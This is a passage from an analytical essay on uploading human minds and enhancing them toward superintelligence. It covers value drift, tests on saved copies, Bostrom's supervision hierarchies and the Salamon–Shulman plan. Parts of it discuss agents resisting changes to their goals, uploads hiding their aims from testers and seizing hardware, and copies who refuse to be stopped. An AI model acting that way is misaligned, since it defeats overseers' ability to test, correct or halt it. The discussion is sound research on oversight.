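*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states a related rule, that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage, because evolution would probably have made it already if it were an advantage. But a disadvantage for our ancestors need not be one for an upload. A larger brain needed more food and had to fit through the birth canal, and an upload has neither problem. Some enhancements that evolution didn't produce may therefore benefit an upload. They could still disrupt the rest of the brain, which didn't evolve alongside them.

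Hanson, commenting on the 2009 essay, thought it should be fairly safe to speed up every part of the brain equally, or to add neurons everywhere in the same proportion and then experiment with the relative sizes of different regions. Another reader objected that brains learn by associating events that happen close together. If an upload running at 1,000 times human speed told a joke to a friend with a biological brain, and the friend laughed one second later, the upload would wait about 17 minutes, by her own sense of time, to hear the laugh. The parts of her mind would still work together, but their timing would no longer match the world she had learned to live in. She would do better among other uploads running at her speed.

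Yudkowsky thinks safe enhancement might be possible with help from an advanced AI, which might be able to change one part of a brain while adjusting everything that depends on it. Without such help, he expects people to proceed by trial and error, which he describes as "a desperate race against madness". People might never notice small shifts in what an upload cares about. A test would reveal within a minute that an upload can no longer add, but an upload who cares slightly less about strangers could go on passing tests for years.

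### Why an agent would protect its goals

The upload would presumably want to help prevent this. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to stop others from modifying its goals, unless its designers had explicitly counteracted the tendency. He assumes that a self-improving system would express its goals as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

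His later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that it plays ten games of chess a day and would play five of each after the change. The robot has to judge the change by the goal it has now, which gives checkers no value, so it would lose five games a day and gain nothing. More generally, an agent with a utility function U that is considering a switch to V compares

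expected U if it keeps U, with expected U if it switches to V

If its abilities stay the same, an agent will rarely achieve more of U by aiming at V than by aiming at U.

But an enhancement also changes the agent's abilities. If the same modification let the robot play three times as fast, it would play 15 games of chess a day and 15 of checkers. Since 15 is more than 10, a robot that cares only about chess should accept. Taking the extra speed and keeping its old goal would give it 30 games of chess a day, but it may not be able to get one without the other. After accepting, it would judge the next offer by its new goal. A series of changes that each made sense at the time could leave the robot playing no chess at all.

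An upload who wanted to cure malaria might face the same choice. If a redesign would make her a far better scientist but slightly less concerned about malaria, refusing it could lead to more deaths from the disease.

Omohundro also describes unusual cases where an agent would accept a new goal. A very poor system might accept a marketer's money in exchange for coming to want to promote his products, and a criminal system might agree to rehabilitation because the alternative was worse. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or because it already wanted to be more compassionate.

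### Human values are not stored in one place

Omohundro assumes that an agent can identify its goal and keep it. In the *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he expects self-improving systems to begin by clarifying their goals. A robot that plays two games, for example, would decide how much each is worth. Once it has those numbers, it can copy them exactly into a more capable successor.

An upload has no such list to copy. Suppose that Ruth, a nurse, has been uploaded because everyone who knows her trusts her. Her kindness consists partly of her habit of looking at people's faces, her discomfort when someone is in pain, and her beliefs about what helps. If engineers sharpen her concentration so that faces no longer distract her, she may become less kind even though she would still say the same things about kindness. They can't keep her values fixed and upgrade everything else, because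 many of the parts they want to upgrade are also part of her values.

Ruth could try to list her values. She would have to decide how many evenings with her sister are worth one stranger's broken leg, and make similar trade-offs for everything else she cares about. She would certainly leave things out. If the engineers then redesigned her to follow the list, they would preserve her mistakes along with her values.

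Computers make it possible to keep the old Ruth. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could protect stored values from accidental change for millions or even billions of years, and the same technique would protect a saved upload. But someone could have a perfect recording of Ruth's whole mind and still not know how to build a more intelligent mind that cares about the same things. A commenter on the forum post *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* writes that nobody knows an obvious way to scale up intelligence while keeping preferences fixed, and that this is a problem for enhanced humans as well as for AI.

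People also guard their values less closely than Omohundro's robot would. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values change, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if she doesn't much like children now. This weakens the prediction that an upload would resist every change to her values. Even if she wanted to resist, she might not know which changes to refuse.

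### Drift or growth

Keeping all of Ruth's values exactly as they are would be a mistake, because some of them are probably wrong. The engineers therefore have to distinguish value drift, which she would have rejected beforehand, from moral growth, which is an improvement that comes from understanding something she had missed.

In easy cases, a person's reasons distinguish a considered change in values from a loss of them. A man who stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse can explain what changed his mind, and before the visit he might have agreed that conditions there were relevant. If he stopped caring about his daughter after an upgrade to his memory, he would have no such explanation, or only one he had made up afterwards.

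Drift is harder to distinguish from growth when the original would have refused to change for any reason. A slave owner in 1800 might have rejected any treatment that would turn him into an abolitionist. He would have called the change drift, though almost everyone now would call it growth. But he would also have rejected a treatment that made him cruel to his own children, so we can't use his refusal to tell the two treatments apart.

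Asking him afterwards is no better. He would judge the change by his new values, so he would approve of it whether he had become an abolitionist or a worse father. A lack of regret proves very little, since someone who had deleted most of her own intelligence might not regret that either.

A better test is to let the original hear the changed mind's reasons. If Ruth's enhanced copy has stopped believing in a rule she used to follow, the copy can explain why to the saved Ruth, who may recognise a fact or argument she had overlooked. This should work reasonably well while the two have similar abilities. Once the copy is much more intelligent, she could be right for reasons Ruth can't follow, or wrong but persuasive enough to convince her anyway.

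Danaher gives an extreme example of how augmentation could corrupt a benevolent mind, in which a superintelligent human decides that people should not have children and that the annihilation of humanity would be morally best. But some philosophers already think it wrong to have children, so a belief of this kind doesn't by itself show that a mind has been corrupted. The case is frightening because the superintelligence might act on its conclusion before anyone could check it. Nobody could undo the result of a mistake, and waiting a century to act on a correct conclusion would usually do much less harm. An upload might therefore accept restrictions on irreversible actions, even if she was confident of her new views.

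Another check could be adapted from Bostrom's proposal to ask several differently built question-answering AIs the same question without letting them communicate. There are many ways to be wrong, so if the AIs agree, their answer is more likely to be true. Engineers could similarly enhance Ruth's copies by different methods and see whether they reached the same moral conclusions. If only the copies with enlarged memories changed their minds, the enlargement would probably be the cause. If all the copies did, there would be some reason to think they had noticed something Ruth had missed. But they would all have started as Ruth, so they might just as easily be exaggerating a prejudice she already had.

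### Testing a change on a copy

Since engineers can save and copy an upload, they don't have to try a change on the only Ruth there is. To give her a larger working memory, they could proceed in five stages:

1. They save her complete state.
2. They start two copies from it and change the working memory of only one. The other is a control.
3. They let both copies live through the same subjective year, which includes boredom, arguments and some chances to cheat when nobody seems to be watching.
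4. They compare the changed copy with the control and with the Ruth they saved.
5. They keep the changed copy if they are satisfied. If not, they stop her and return to the saved state.

The engineers would need an unenhanced copy as a control because anyone changes over a year. They would probably need several enhanced and several unenhanced copies, since two copies of the same brain may come to differ by chance.

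Bostrom describes a version for a large group of uploads. The group tests each enhancement on a few members first, and a panel of members who have not yet received it studies the effects. If the panel finds that the enhancement has corrupted the test subjects, they get no further enhancements and lose their say in important decisions. Otherwise, everyone else can have it. The panel members are then only slightly less capable than the members they are judging. Bostrom would also leave some members entirely unmodified so they could keep reviewing the others through many rounds of enhancement.

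That last precaution catches drift that is too small to detect at any single step. Suppose each change makes Ruth give 1% less weight to strangers' interests, and the engineers can't detect a difference smaller than 5%. If they compare each copy only with the one before, they will never notice the drift, even though after 50 changes she will give strangers about 61% of the weight she once did. Comparing each copy with the original Ruth would reveal it at the sixth change.

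But a copy who has become wiser will differ from the original too. Rejecting every difference would rule out growth, but if the engineers accept every difference the copy can explain well, a clever copy may talk them into anything.

Another problem with the tests, according to Bostrom, is that testers can check their methods only on minds within the existing range of ability, but then have to apply them to minds outside it. An upload might also hide her real aims when she thinks someone is watching. Testers can run her from the same saved state through many temptations, but she may suspect that the situation isn't real. The results also become less informative as new experiences move her further from the state they tested.

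For this reason Bostrom would like monitoring to continue after the tests. In one arrangement, each layer of uploads supervises a layer twice its size, and supervisors can read their subordinates' thoughts, pause them or restore them to an earlier state. The supervisors add at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 times the cost of the workers, so supervision at most doubles the total cost. Bostrom, who also compares this system to a North Korean labour camp, thinks it might remain stable even if each supervisor were somewhat less intelligent than the uploads below her, because her other advantages would be so great.

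When a test reveals a problem, engineers might try to repair the copy instead of stopping her. Bostrom suggests digital equivalents of psychoactive drugs. MDMA can temporarily increase empathy and oxytocin can increase trust, though the effects vary greatly with the person's circumstances. *Superintelligence 22* expresses doubt that drugs could correct values precisely. If people knew enough to design such a drug, they would probably also know how to specify an AI's values, and they would have much less need for augmentation.

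### Fifty steps

Even good tests will miss something if the engineers use them often enough. Suppose the way from Ruth to a superintelligence takes 50 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of a harmful change that the tests don't catch. The chance that a single step is free of unnoticed harm is 0.98, so the chance of at least one harmful change over all 50 is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. On average, one harmful change gets through.

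This sum assumes that the result of one step doesn't affect the risk of another, which may not be true. In a hypothetical case, there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests have a blind spot for Ruth's kind of mind. If they do, each step has a 20% risk of unnoticed harm, and if they don't, there is no risk. The average risk at each step is still 2%, but the chance of any unnoticed harm over 50 steps falls to about 10%. When harm occurs, though, Ruth suffers ten harmful changes on average instead of one or two.

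Yudkowsky's argument suggests instead that each change uses up some of the brain's tolerance and makes the next more dangerous. If the risk starts at 2% per change and doubles every ten changes, some unnoticed harm is almost certain.

Better tests lower the risk. The 2% could arise because 10% of changes do harm and the tests miss a fifth of those. A second test that also misses a fifth, independently of the first, would cut the unnoticed harm to 0.4% a step. If both tests rely on asking Ruth how she feels, they will tend to miss the same harms, and the second will add little.

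| Assumption | Unnoticed harm at each step | At least one in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One test that misses a fifth of harmful changes | 2% | 64% |
| Two independent tests, each missing a fifth | 0.4% | 18% |
| One test that misses a fiftieth | 0.2% | 10% |
| A one-in-ten chance of a blind spot | 0% or 20% | 10% |
| Risk doubles every ten steps | 2%, rising to 32% | 99.9% |

The total risk would stay within 1% only if each step had at most about a one-in-5,000 chance of unnoticed harm. If 10% of changes were harmful, the tests would have to catch 99.8% of the harmful ones.

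The chance that Ruth ends up a monster is lower than 64%, because some harmful changes would be minor and the engineers might be able to reverse others. If they discovered at step 20 that something had gone wrong at step 12, they could go back to the state they saved after step 11 and lose only the work since. That works only while they can see the problem and have the power to reverse it, and by step 45 Ruth might be better than they are at finding problems and hiding them.

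### The copies who fail

Each test also creates people whom the engineers may later stop. If each step needs five changed copies and five controls, and the engineers keep one of the ten, they will stop 450 copies over 50 steps. Each copy will have lived for a year, made friends and formed plans.

The danger of creating a superintelligence and the moral status of the minds involved are different problems, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat them separately in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It may be very hard to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of AI has any moral status. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that people are more likely to recognise it in an upload. If Ruth is conscious, her copies are too, and an experiment that would be wrong to perform on her is presumably wrong to perform on them.

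Every copy will remember agreeing to the experiment. But Ruth agreed before any copy existed, and the copy who has to stop may have changed her mind. This is especially awkward if the enhancement worked as intended and she now sees a good reason to refuse. The engineers can't simply treat her refusal as a sign of damage, because they would then be using the test to justify ignoring her.

Bostrom suggests using only volunteers, who could withdraw at any time and would have comfortable surroundings and enough rest. Engineers would store the copies they stopped and promise to run them again under better conditions once the dangerous period was over. An upload, unlike a person with a biological brain, can stop running without losing the information that makes her up. A stored copy might therefore be more like someone asleep than someone dead, as long as a later generation kept the promise. Storing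 her would do nothing about suffering during the test, and a copy whose mind had broken down might need treatment before it would be right to wake her.

All this would take time and money, and Bostrom thinks a project in close competition might not be able to do it unless its rivals had to do the same. More effective tests also tend to be worse for the people who take them. A year-long test finds more faults than a week-long one, but the copies who fail have more to lose, and the most revealing temptations require deceiving the copies.

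Bostrom also warns that moral restrictions might hold back research into upload motivation while other research continued to make uploads more capable. Uploads could then become superintelligent before anyone had learned to check or adjust what they wanted. A society that forbids tests on motivation should therefore be slow to allow enhancement.

### A long interval, many small steps or no enhancement

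Small steps seem obviously safer than large ones, but this depends on how the risk changes with the size of the step. Suppose the engineers replace the 50 steps with 100 that are half as large:

- If each smaller step is still 2% risky, perhaps because most mistakes come from the operation itself, the total risk rises from 64% to 87%.
- If each is half as risky, the total hardly changes.
- If each is only a quarter as risky, it falls to 39%.

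Yudkowsky's account of the brain somewhat supports the last possibility. If parts fail when a change takes them outside the range in which they can adapt, a small enough change might do no harm, and the rest of the brain might have time to adjust before the next one. But enough small changes in the same direction will also take parts outside that range. Engineers would have to measure the risk, which they could do only by trying changes of different sizes on somebody.

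A long interval between uploading and superintelligence would leave more time to develop tests of an upload's values before they were needed. Much of that time could be subjective. At 100 times human speed, fifty tests that each lasted a subjective year could be run one after another in six months, and a panel of unenhanced uploads could review the results just as fast. If people with biological brains had to approve each step, and took a month each time, the reviews alone would take more than four years. Waiting for them would be worthwhile at least some of the time, because the values of uploads who all live in the same fast society might drift in the same direction without any of them noticing.

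Waiting also affects values. Ruth would change over 50 years of ordinary life, and selective copying could change the values of a population of uploads even if each one stayed the same. Restarting her from the saved state every few months would prevent drift, but also moral growth.

Leaving Ruth unenhanced avoids the dangers of redesign, though whether rival projects would agree to do the same with their uploads is a policy question. Ruth may not sacrifice much at first, because engineers could run her faster and copy her before altering anything. Both are less likely than redesign to upset the balance between the parts of her brain. As long as she stays within the human range of ability, people know roughly what to look for when judging her character. The first few redesigns might keep her within that range. At some later step she would understand things that nobody on the panel could, and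 the panel's approval would no longer be good evidence that her values were sound.

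## Salamon and Shulman's plan to use the interval before enhancement

Uploads with ordinary human minds could do a great deal of careful work before anyone made one of them superintelligent. Anna Salamon presents a plan for this, developed with Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The uploads would work out how to build a superintelligent AI that doesn't kill everyone. Shulman had argued elsewhere that copied workers could reach superintelligence very quickly, so the plan depends on getting similar workers to hold back from doing so.

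### Four years that become 4,000

Salamon worries that people will develop AI in a race, in which a project that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't. A project with a long lead can afford to stop. She points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. Suppose a project has the same lead in brain emulation, and enough hardware to run its uploads at 1,000 times human speed. Before a rival caught up, they would have

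4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

in which to design safety measures. At 100 times human speed they would have 400.

Salamon sees other advantages too. People already know roughly how humans behave, so they could prepare safeguards for uploads before the first one existed. A project could test a candidate in difficult situations, restart her from the same saved state and test her again before trusting her with a job. Uploads might also take a longer view than other people, since they could live for a very long time and would already have seen one radical technology arrive.

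Uploaded researchers would also find it easier to keep up with AI experiments. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. A researcher who can follow an AI program as it runs today will be unable to follow it on a computer 1,000 times as fast. But if she is an upload running on the new hardware, she sees the program run at the old pace and has as good a chance as before of noticing a problem and stopping it. This helps only with gains in speed, so she will still have more to keep track of if developers use the new hardware to build larger systems.

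### What the example assumes

The four years are calendar years, so the lead has to last that long. Hanson expected the closest rival to be about a year behind, which would give the uploads 1,000 subjective years. Spies could shorten the lead, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb. A lead in brain emulation also doesn't protect against a rival who is about to build superintelligent AI without uploads. If that rival is three months from finishing, the uploads have 250 subjective years.

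Salamon makes the uploads' speed conditional on "a lot of hardware", so the plan depends on a large hardware overhang. According to the 2026 memo on brain emulation, the first uploads are expected to run at no more than about five times human speed. At that rate, an upload would experience at most about 20 years in four calendar years.

The uploads must also be able to work without waiting for the outside world, which may be impossible when they test an AI system. At 1,000 times human speed, a training run that takes one calendar month would last 83 years for the upload waiting for the result. The table gives the number of years that the work done in a four-year lead would take at human speed, calculated with Amdahl's law.

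| Speed of the uploads | No waiting | 1% of the work has to wait | 10% has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| 100 times human | 400 | 201 | 37 |
| 1,000 times human | 4,000 | 364 | 40 |

If a tenth of the work has to wait, increasing the speed from 100 to 1,000 times normal adds only about three years. Even so, 40 years would be very valuable to a project that would otherwise have four. But more time may not be what the problem needs, since a few uploads with the same blind spots might achieve less in 4,000 years than a large field of researchers who disagree with each other would in ten.

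### Why emulation is "not a stable state"

Salamon doesn't expect this period to last. She calls whole brain emulation "not a stable state" and thinks it would lead either to AI or to a permanent end to research. She lists four states the world would stay in once it reached them: extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one they don't. The present isn't stable either, so she asks whether uploads would make a good outcome more likely, and thinks they probably would.

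Several pressures would end the period:

- If human researchers can design AI, uploaded researchers can design it faster.
- Experimenters could breed better uploads, as Shulman proposed. Once they start editing brains, Salamon warns, the results could quickly become inhuman.
- The copies of a single upload could take over much of the world's hardware, by buying it or by hacking, and use it to invent powerful AI.
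- Competition could wear away human values, especially if employers learned to engineer job skills separately from the rest of the mind.

Running the uploads faster doesn't relieve these pressures. Suppose that learning to build safe AI takes 500 subjective years and learning to enhance an upload takes 50. If everyone runs ten times as fast, both discoveries come ten times sooner, but enhancement still comes first. The project therefore needs both a lead over rivals and a way to stop its own people from enhancing uploads before they learn to build safe AI.

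If the plan succeeds, superintelligence could arrive without anyone enhancing an upload. The uploads would design a superintelligent AI and could decide afterwards whether to be enhanced themselves, perhaps with its help.

### Christiano's deliberating upload

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a way for a simulated person to think for a very long time without using any calendar time. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for telling an AI how to find out what it should aim for, instead of telling it the answer. In Christiano's construction, this works roughly as follows:

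1. Someone describes a person's mind so precisely that what she would do in a given situation becomes a mathematical fact.
2. The description places her in a virtual environment where she can think for an extremely long time.
3. When she is ready, she types a utility function at a terminal.
4. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever function she would type.

The AI has to work out what she would probably type without running the simulation, which would take far too much computing power. Mathematicians can similarly prove facts about numbers too large to write down. The AI might have no idea what she would conclude about the ideal length of a life, but be almost certain that she wouldn't ask for everyone's death.

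She could deliberate for a million years, and no rival could interrupt her. However, this wouldn't delay superintelligence, because only an extremely capable AI could use her conclusions. She begins with an ordinary human mind, and the system that depends on her judgement is already far more powerful than she is.

Christiano doesn't consider this an adequate solution. He claims only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. An AI might become dangerous before it could predict what she would type. She might also go mad or lose her values after thousands of years of thought, with nobody outside to notice.

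A stranger problem arises if she thinks about the AI trying to predict her. What she types could then depend on how she expects the AI to behave, so it might be able to steer her towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Salamon's uploads would at least be running, and other people could argue with them, although the uploads would experience a day's wait for an answer as nearly three years.

### Two dangerous transitions

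Even if Salamon's plan worked, the world would have to survive the arrival of uploads and then, separately, the arrival of superintelligent AI. Bostrom discusses this in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the passage, gives three reasons why uploads might be safer than AI, along with his doubts:

- People know more about how human minds perform. But they know less about how a modified upload would behave.
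- Uploads would inherit human values. But an imperfect copy might not keep them, and humans are often not very nice.
- Takeoff might be slower, which would make it easier to control. But it is not clear that it would be slower, and a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several rival powers will emerge.

The later transition to AI should be less explosive than if humans faced it alone. Many fast minds would already exist, and they might find AI easier to control if they were closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation could also use its uploads to extend its lead, then develop AI with little interference from others. Bostrom thinks uploads probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but he is unsure whether they reduce the total risk.

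Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI has a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of uploads has an 8% risk. Developing uploads first is then safer only if their extra years of thought cut the risk of the transition to AI by more than a third, from 20% to below about 13%. If they cut it to 10%, the total risk is about 17%. If they don't cut it at all, the total is about 26%.

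According to the same summary, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that humans can solve the AI control problem and who expects uploads and AI to become possible at about the same time. If AI is likely to arrive decades earlier, extra money for brain scanning probably won't change which comes first.

### Research on uploads may produce AI first

Trying to develop uploads first could bring AI sooner. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writes that before researchers could copy a person faithfully, they would probably be able to make a cruder emulation with a distorted, "human-ish" mind. Even before that, he expects their work to spill over into brain-inspired AI, which he calls neuromorphic.

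Bostrom would rather people worked out AI from mathematical principles, because they would be more likely to understand what they were building. He compares brain-inspired AI to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* points out that an AI based on only a few insights about the brain might also be very unlike a person. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a passage in which he considers it fairly likely that AI will arrive first for this reason, even if emulation research goes quickly.

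Salamon recognises that progress in any of the technologies that uploading requires also helps people build brain-like AI. She thinks neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could speed it up, but AI developers may also have most to gain from neuroscience. She is less sure that anyone could make uploads come first than she is about any other part of the plan.

The forum post that calls emulation research harmful on balance makes the same objection. Its author thinks a true upload would probably be worth the risk, but expects AI companies to exploit partial emulations long before a full one exists, because they are better than brain researchers at finding uses for such discoveries.

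A cautious project might try to leave out whatever would be most useful to AI developers, such as the slow changes by which neurons learn. The resulting emulation would behave normally for perhaps a minute but could not form new memories or ideas. The post's author thinks it would be about as useful as a modern language model, and it couldn't do 4,000 years of research. The project could fill the gap with machine learning, but that would add inhuman ways of learning to a human mind and remove the main reason for trusting uploads. The author also doubts that such a large project could keep its discoveries secret.

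The risk that emulation research will spill over into AI depends on how much researchers have to understand about the brain. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene discussed the question and concluded that such research might not help AI very much. If engineers can copy a brain without a theory of thought, as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap claims, their work will reveal less that AI developers could use.

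The forum author concedes that AI seems to have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have managed to emulate. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day. Since AI is now advancing quickly without copying brains, spill-over seems a less serious objection to the plan than it did in 2014. The more likely problem is that the uploads would arrive too late.

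### Stolen computers and first strikes

If uploads did come first, the risks would depend heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in processor time (CPU cycles). If processor time is easy to steal, uploads are more likely to destabilise relations between states.

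Theft matters because an upload can run more copies of herself on stolen computers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that a billionaire who is a poor leader will probably fail to build a successful organisation. But an upload with 1,000 times the resources could make 1,000 times as many copies, all working towards the same goal.

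Groups of uploads that feared one another would therefore have a reason to attack first. Suppose two groups each have enough hardware for 10,000 uploads. If one seizes half of the other's hardware, it can run 15,000 uploads against the other's 5,000, and its next attack will be easier. At 1,000 times human speed, attackers could do six weeks of planning in one hour. A group that expected to lose such a fight would be strongly tempted to enhance its members, whatever it had promised.

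Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it happened sooner, because processors would be slower then, making its effects more gradual. Salamon's example depends on fast processors, which would give the leading project thousands of years of thought, but would give the same to anyone who steals the uploads or would rather work on enhancement. Slow processors would give the project perhaps a few decades of thought and the rest of the world time to react. They seem safer unless there is an unusually good reason to trust the leading project.

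The paper's advice on secrecy also conflicts with the plan. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that open emulation technology would be safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and free software. However, a project that publishes its methods will struggle to stay four years ahead. Following the advice might reduce the risk of conflict, but it would also lose much of the time Salamon wants to use.

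### What could keep uploads unenhanced

Governments could forbid anyone to redesign an upload. This would be hard to enforce, because an upload learning chess and engineers altering an upload's memory both just change numbers in a computer. Engineers running at 1,000 times human speed would also get nearly three years of work out of each day that inspectors missed. Uploaded inspectors could keep up, as in Shulman's proposal for joint teams, but they would need access to every computer large enough to run an upload. A government with that much access might bring about the totalitarianism on Salamon's list.

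A less drastic approach would be for each upload to own her code and her hardware, so that no employer could edit her without her consent. But some uploads would consent, and if the changes made them more productive, the others would have to follow or lose their jobs. Ownership also wouldn't protect an upload from whoever ran the machine. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley said that engineers could build computers that keep everything encrypted, but that nobody does in practice because they are less convenient. Cloud servers usually decrypt data to process it, so their operators could copy or alter an upload.

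Some technical limits need no enforcement at first, because nobody will know how to improve the first uploads and they will be too expensive to run in secret. Carboncopies argues that a hostile upload would reveal itself by its power consumption and hardware purchases, unless it was in one of the few very large data centres, which people constantly monitor. This is plausible while each upload needs tens of thousands of processors, but less so as that number falls. Monitoring power and purchases also wouldn't expose engineers who redesigned an upload inside an approved data centre, since an enhanced upload needn't use more electricity than an ordinary one.

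Controlling the uploads' minds might be more effective, but it would be much harder to justify. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that in 2080 creates Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of people. To stop her from making subversive plans, the company regularly erases her memory, even when she has done nothing wrong. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do. It also gives her a strong aversion to copying herself or reflecting on her values. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a conscious being like this would be deeply wrong, and that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone resolves these problems.

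Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent the strictest controls. Those controls would also make the work worse. Uploads who forget everything after a few weeks can't think about a problem for 4,000 years, and uploads who are afraid to examine their own values are the wrong people to decide what a superintelligence should care about. To get good answers, a project has to let its uploads remember and reflect, and some of them may conclude that they would do the job better if they were more intelligent.

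## Uploading people after superintelligent AI exists

Salamon's plan needs working uploads before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. In November 2026 a well-known group of forecasters concluded that AI might be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, while people who work on brain emulation still expect a human upload to take decades. If both are right, far more capable minds will already exist when the first person is uploaded. One of those minds may do the uploading, and it could offer to enhance the person on the same day.

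### AI forecasts and emulation forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which made the November forecast, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicted when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group changed its forecast dates only slightly that summer, and judged that real events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

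Its view changed because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

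Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had a model that put the chance of such a speedup at less than 4%. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

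A forecast that moves by years because of one report could move back just as easily, and outsiders can't check much of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that people should expect AI sooner, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

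The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a large panel of experts. The median date for AGI is 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely.

Definitions explain only a little of this gap. The institute defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Lifland's group sets a harder standard, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. But the institute also requires a commercial product that costs no more than five times as much as human labour, so a system that a company kept private could meet only Lifland's definition. That requirement might account for a few years of the gap, but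 hardly for twenty.

The panel also answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report, and progress was already outpacing its short-term forecasts. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated it and experts had somewhat underestimated it. These errors are a good reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, though a forecaster who misjudges a benchmark by a few months could still be right about the long run.

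Nothing similar has happened in brain emulation. The Asimov Press essay predicts a human emulation within a few decades, and the 2026 memo gives the same timeline unless AGI speeds up the work. Modellers still lack basic measurements even for flies. The fruit-fly model behind Eon's demonstration gives every neuron the same electrical threshold because nobody can measure each neuron's threshold, as the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

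AI would probably come first even on the slower forecast, though less certainly. The middle half of the experts' dates for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065, and the middle half of Sandberg's dates for uploading runs from 2053 to 2080. If the two distributions were bell-shaped and independent, uploading would come first about three times in ten. They aren't independent, because AGI would speed up uploading, but that would happen only after AGI exists, so it wouldn't change which comes first. On Lifland's dates, uploading has almost no chance of coming first. An international pause on AI could change the order if it lasted for decades and didn't restrict brain research.

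### One supplier for both steps

Earlier writers expected a gap between uploading and enhancement mainly because people would learn to copy a brain before they learned to improve one. A superintelligent AI might learn to do both before it uploads anybody, perhaps during the year or so that the 2026 memo allows for preparing and scanning the first brain. Neuroscience would then no longer determine the time between the first upload and the first superintelligence derived from an upload. That time could be zero, or a thousand years if nobody wanted the improvements.

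An AI would have to scan a person before it could learn some of what it needs to enhance them. It might know how to enlarge the working memory of a typical brain but not how the change would affect Ruth, the nurse whose kindness depended partly on noticing people's faces. It could test the change on copies of her, which would raise moral problems, or predict the result without running her, as Christiano's imagined AI does. Nobody knows how detailed a prediction of a person can become before it amounts to running a conscious copy. Still, learning how the change would affect her would probably delay the enhancement only briefly.

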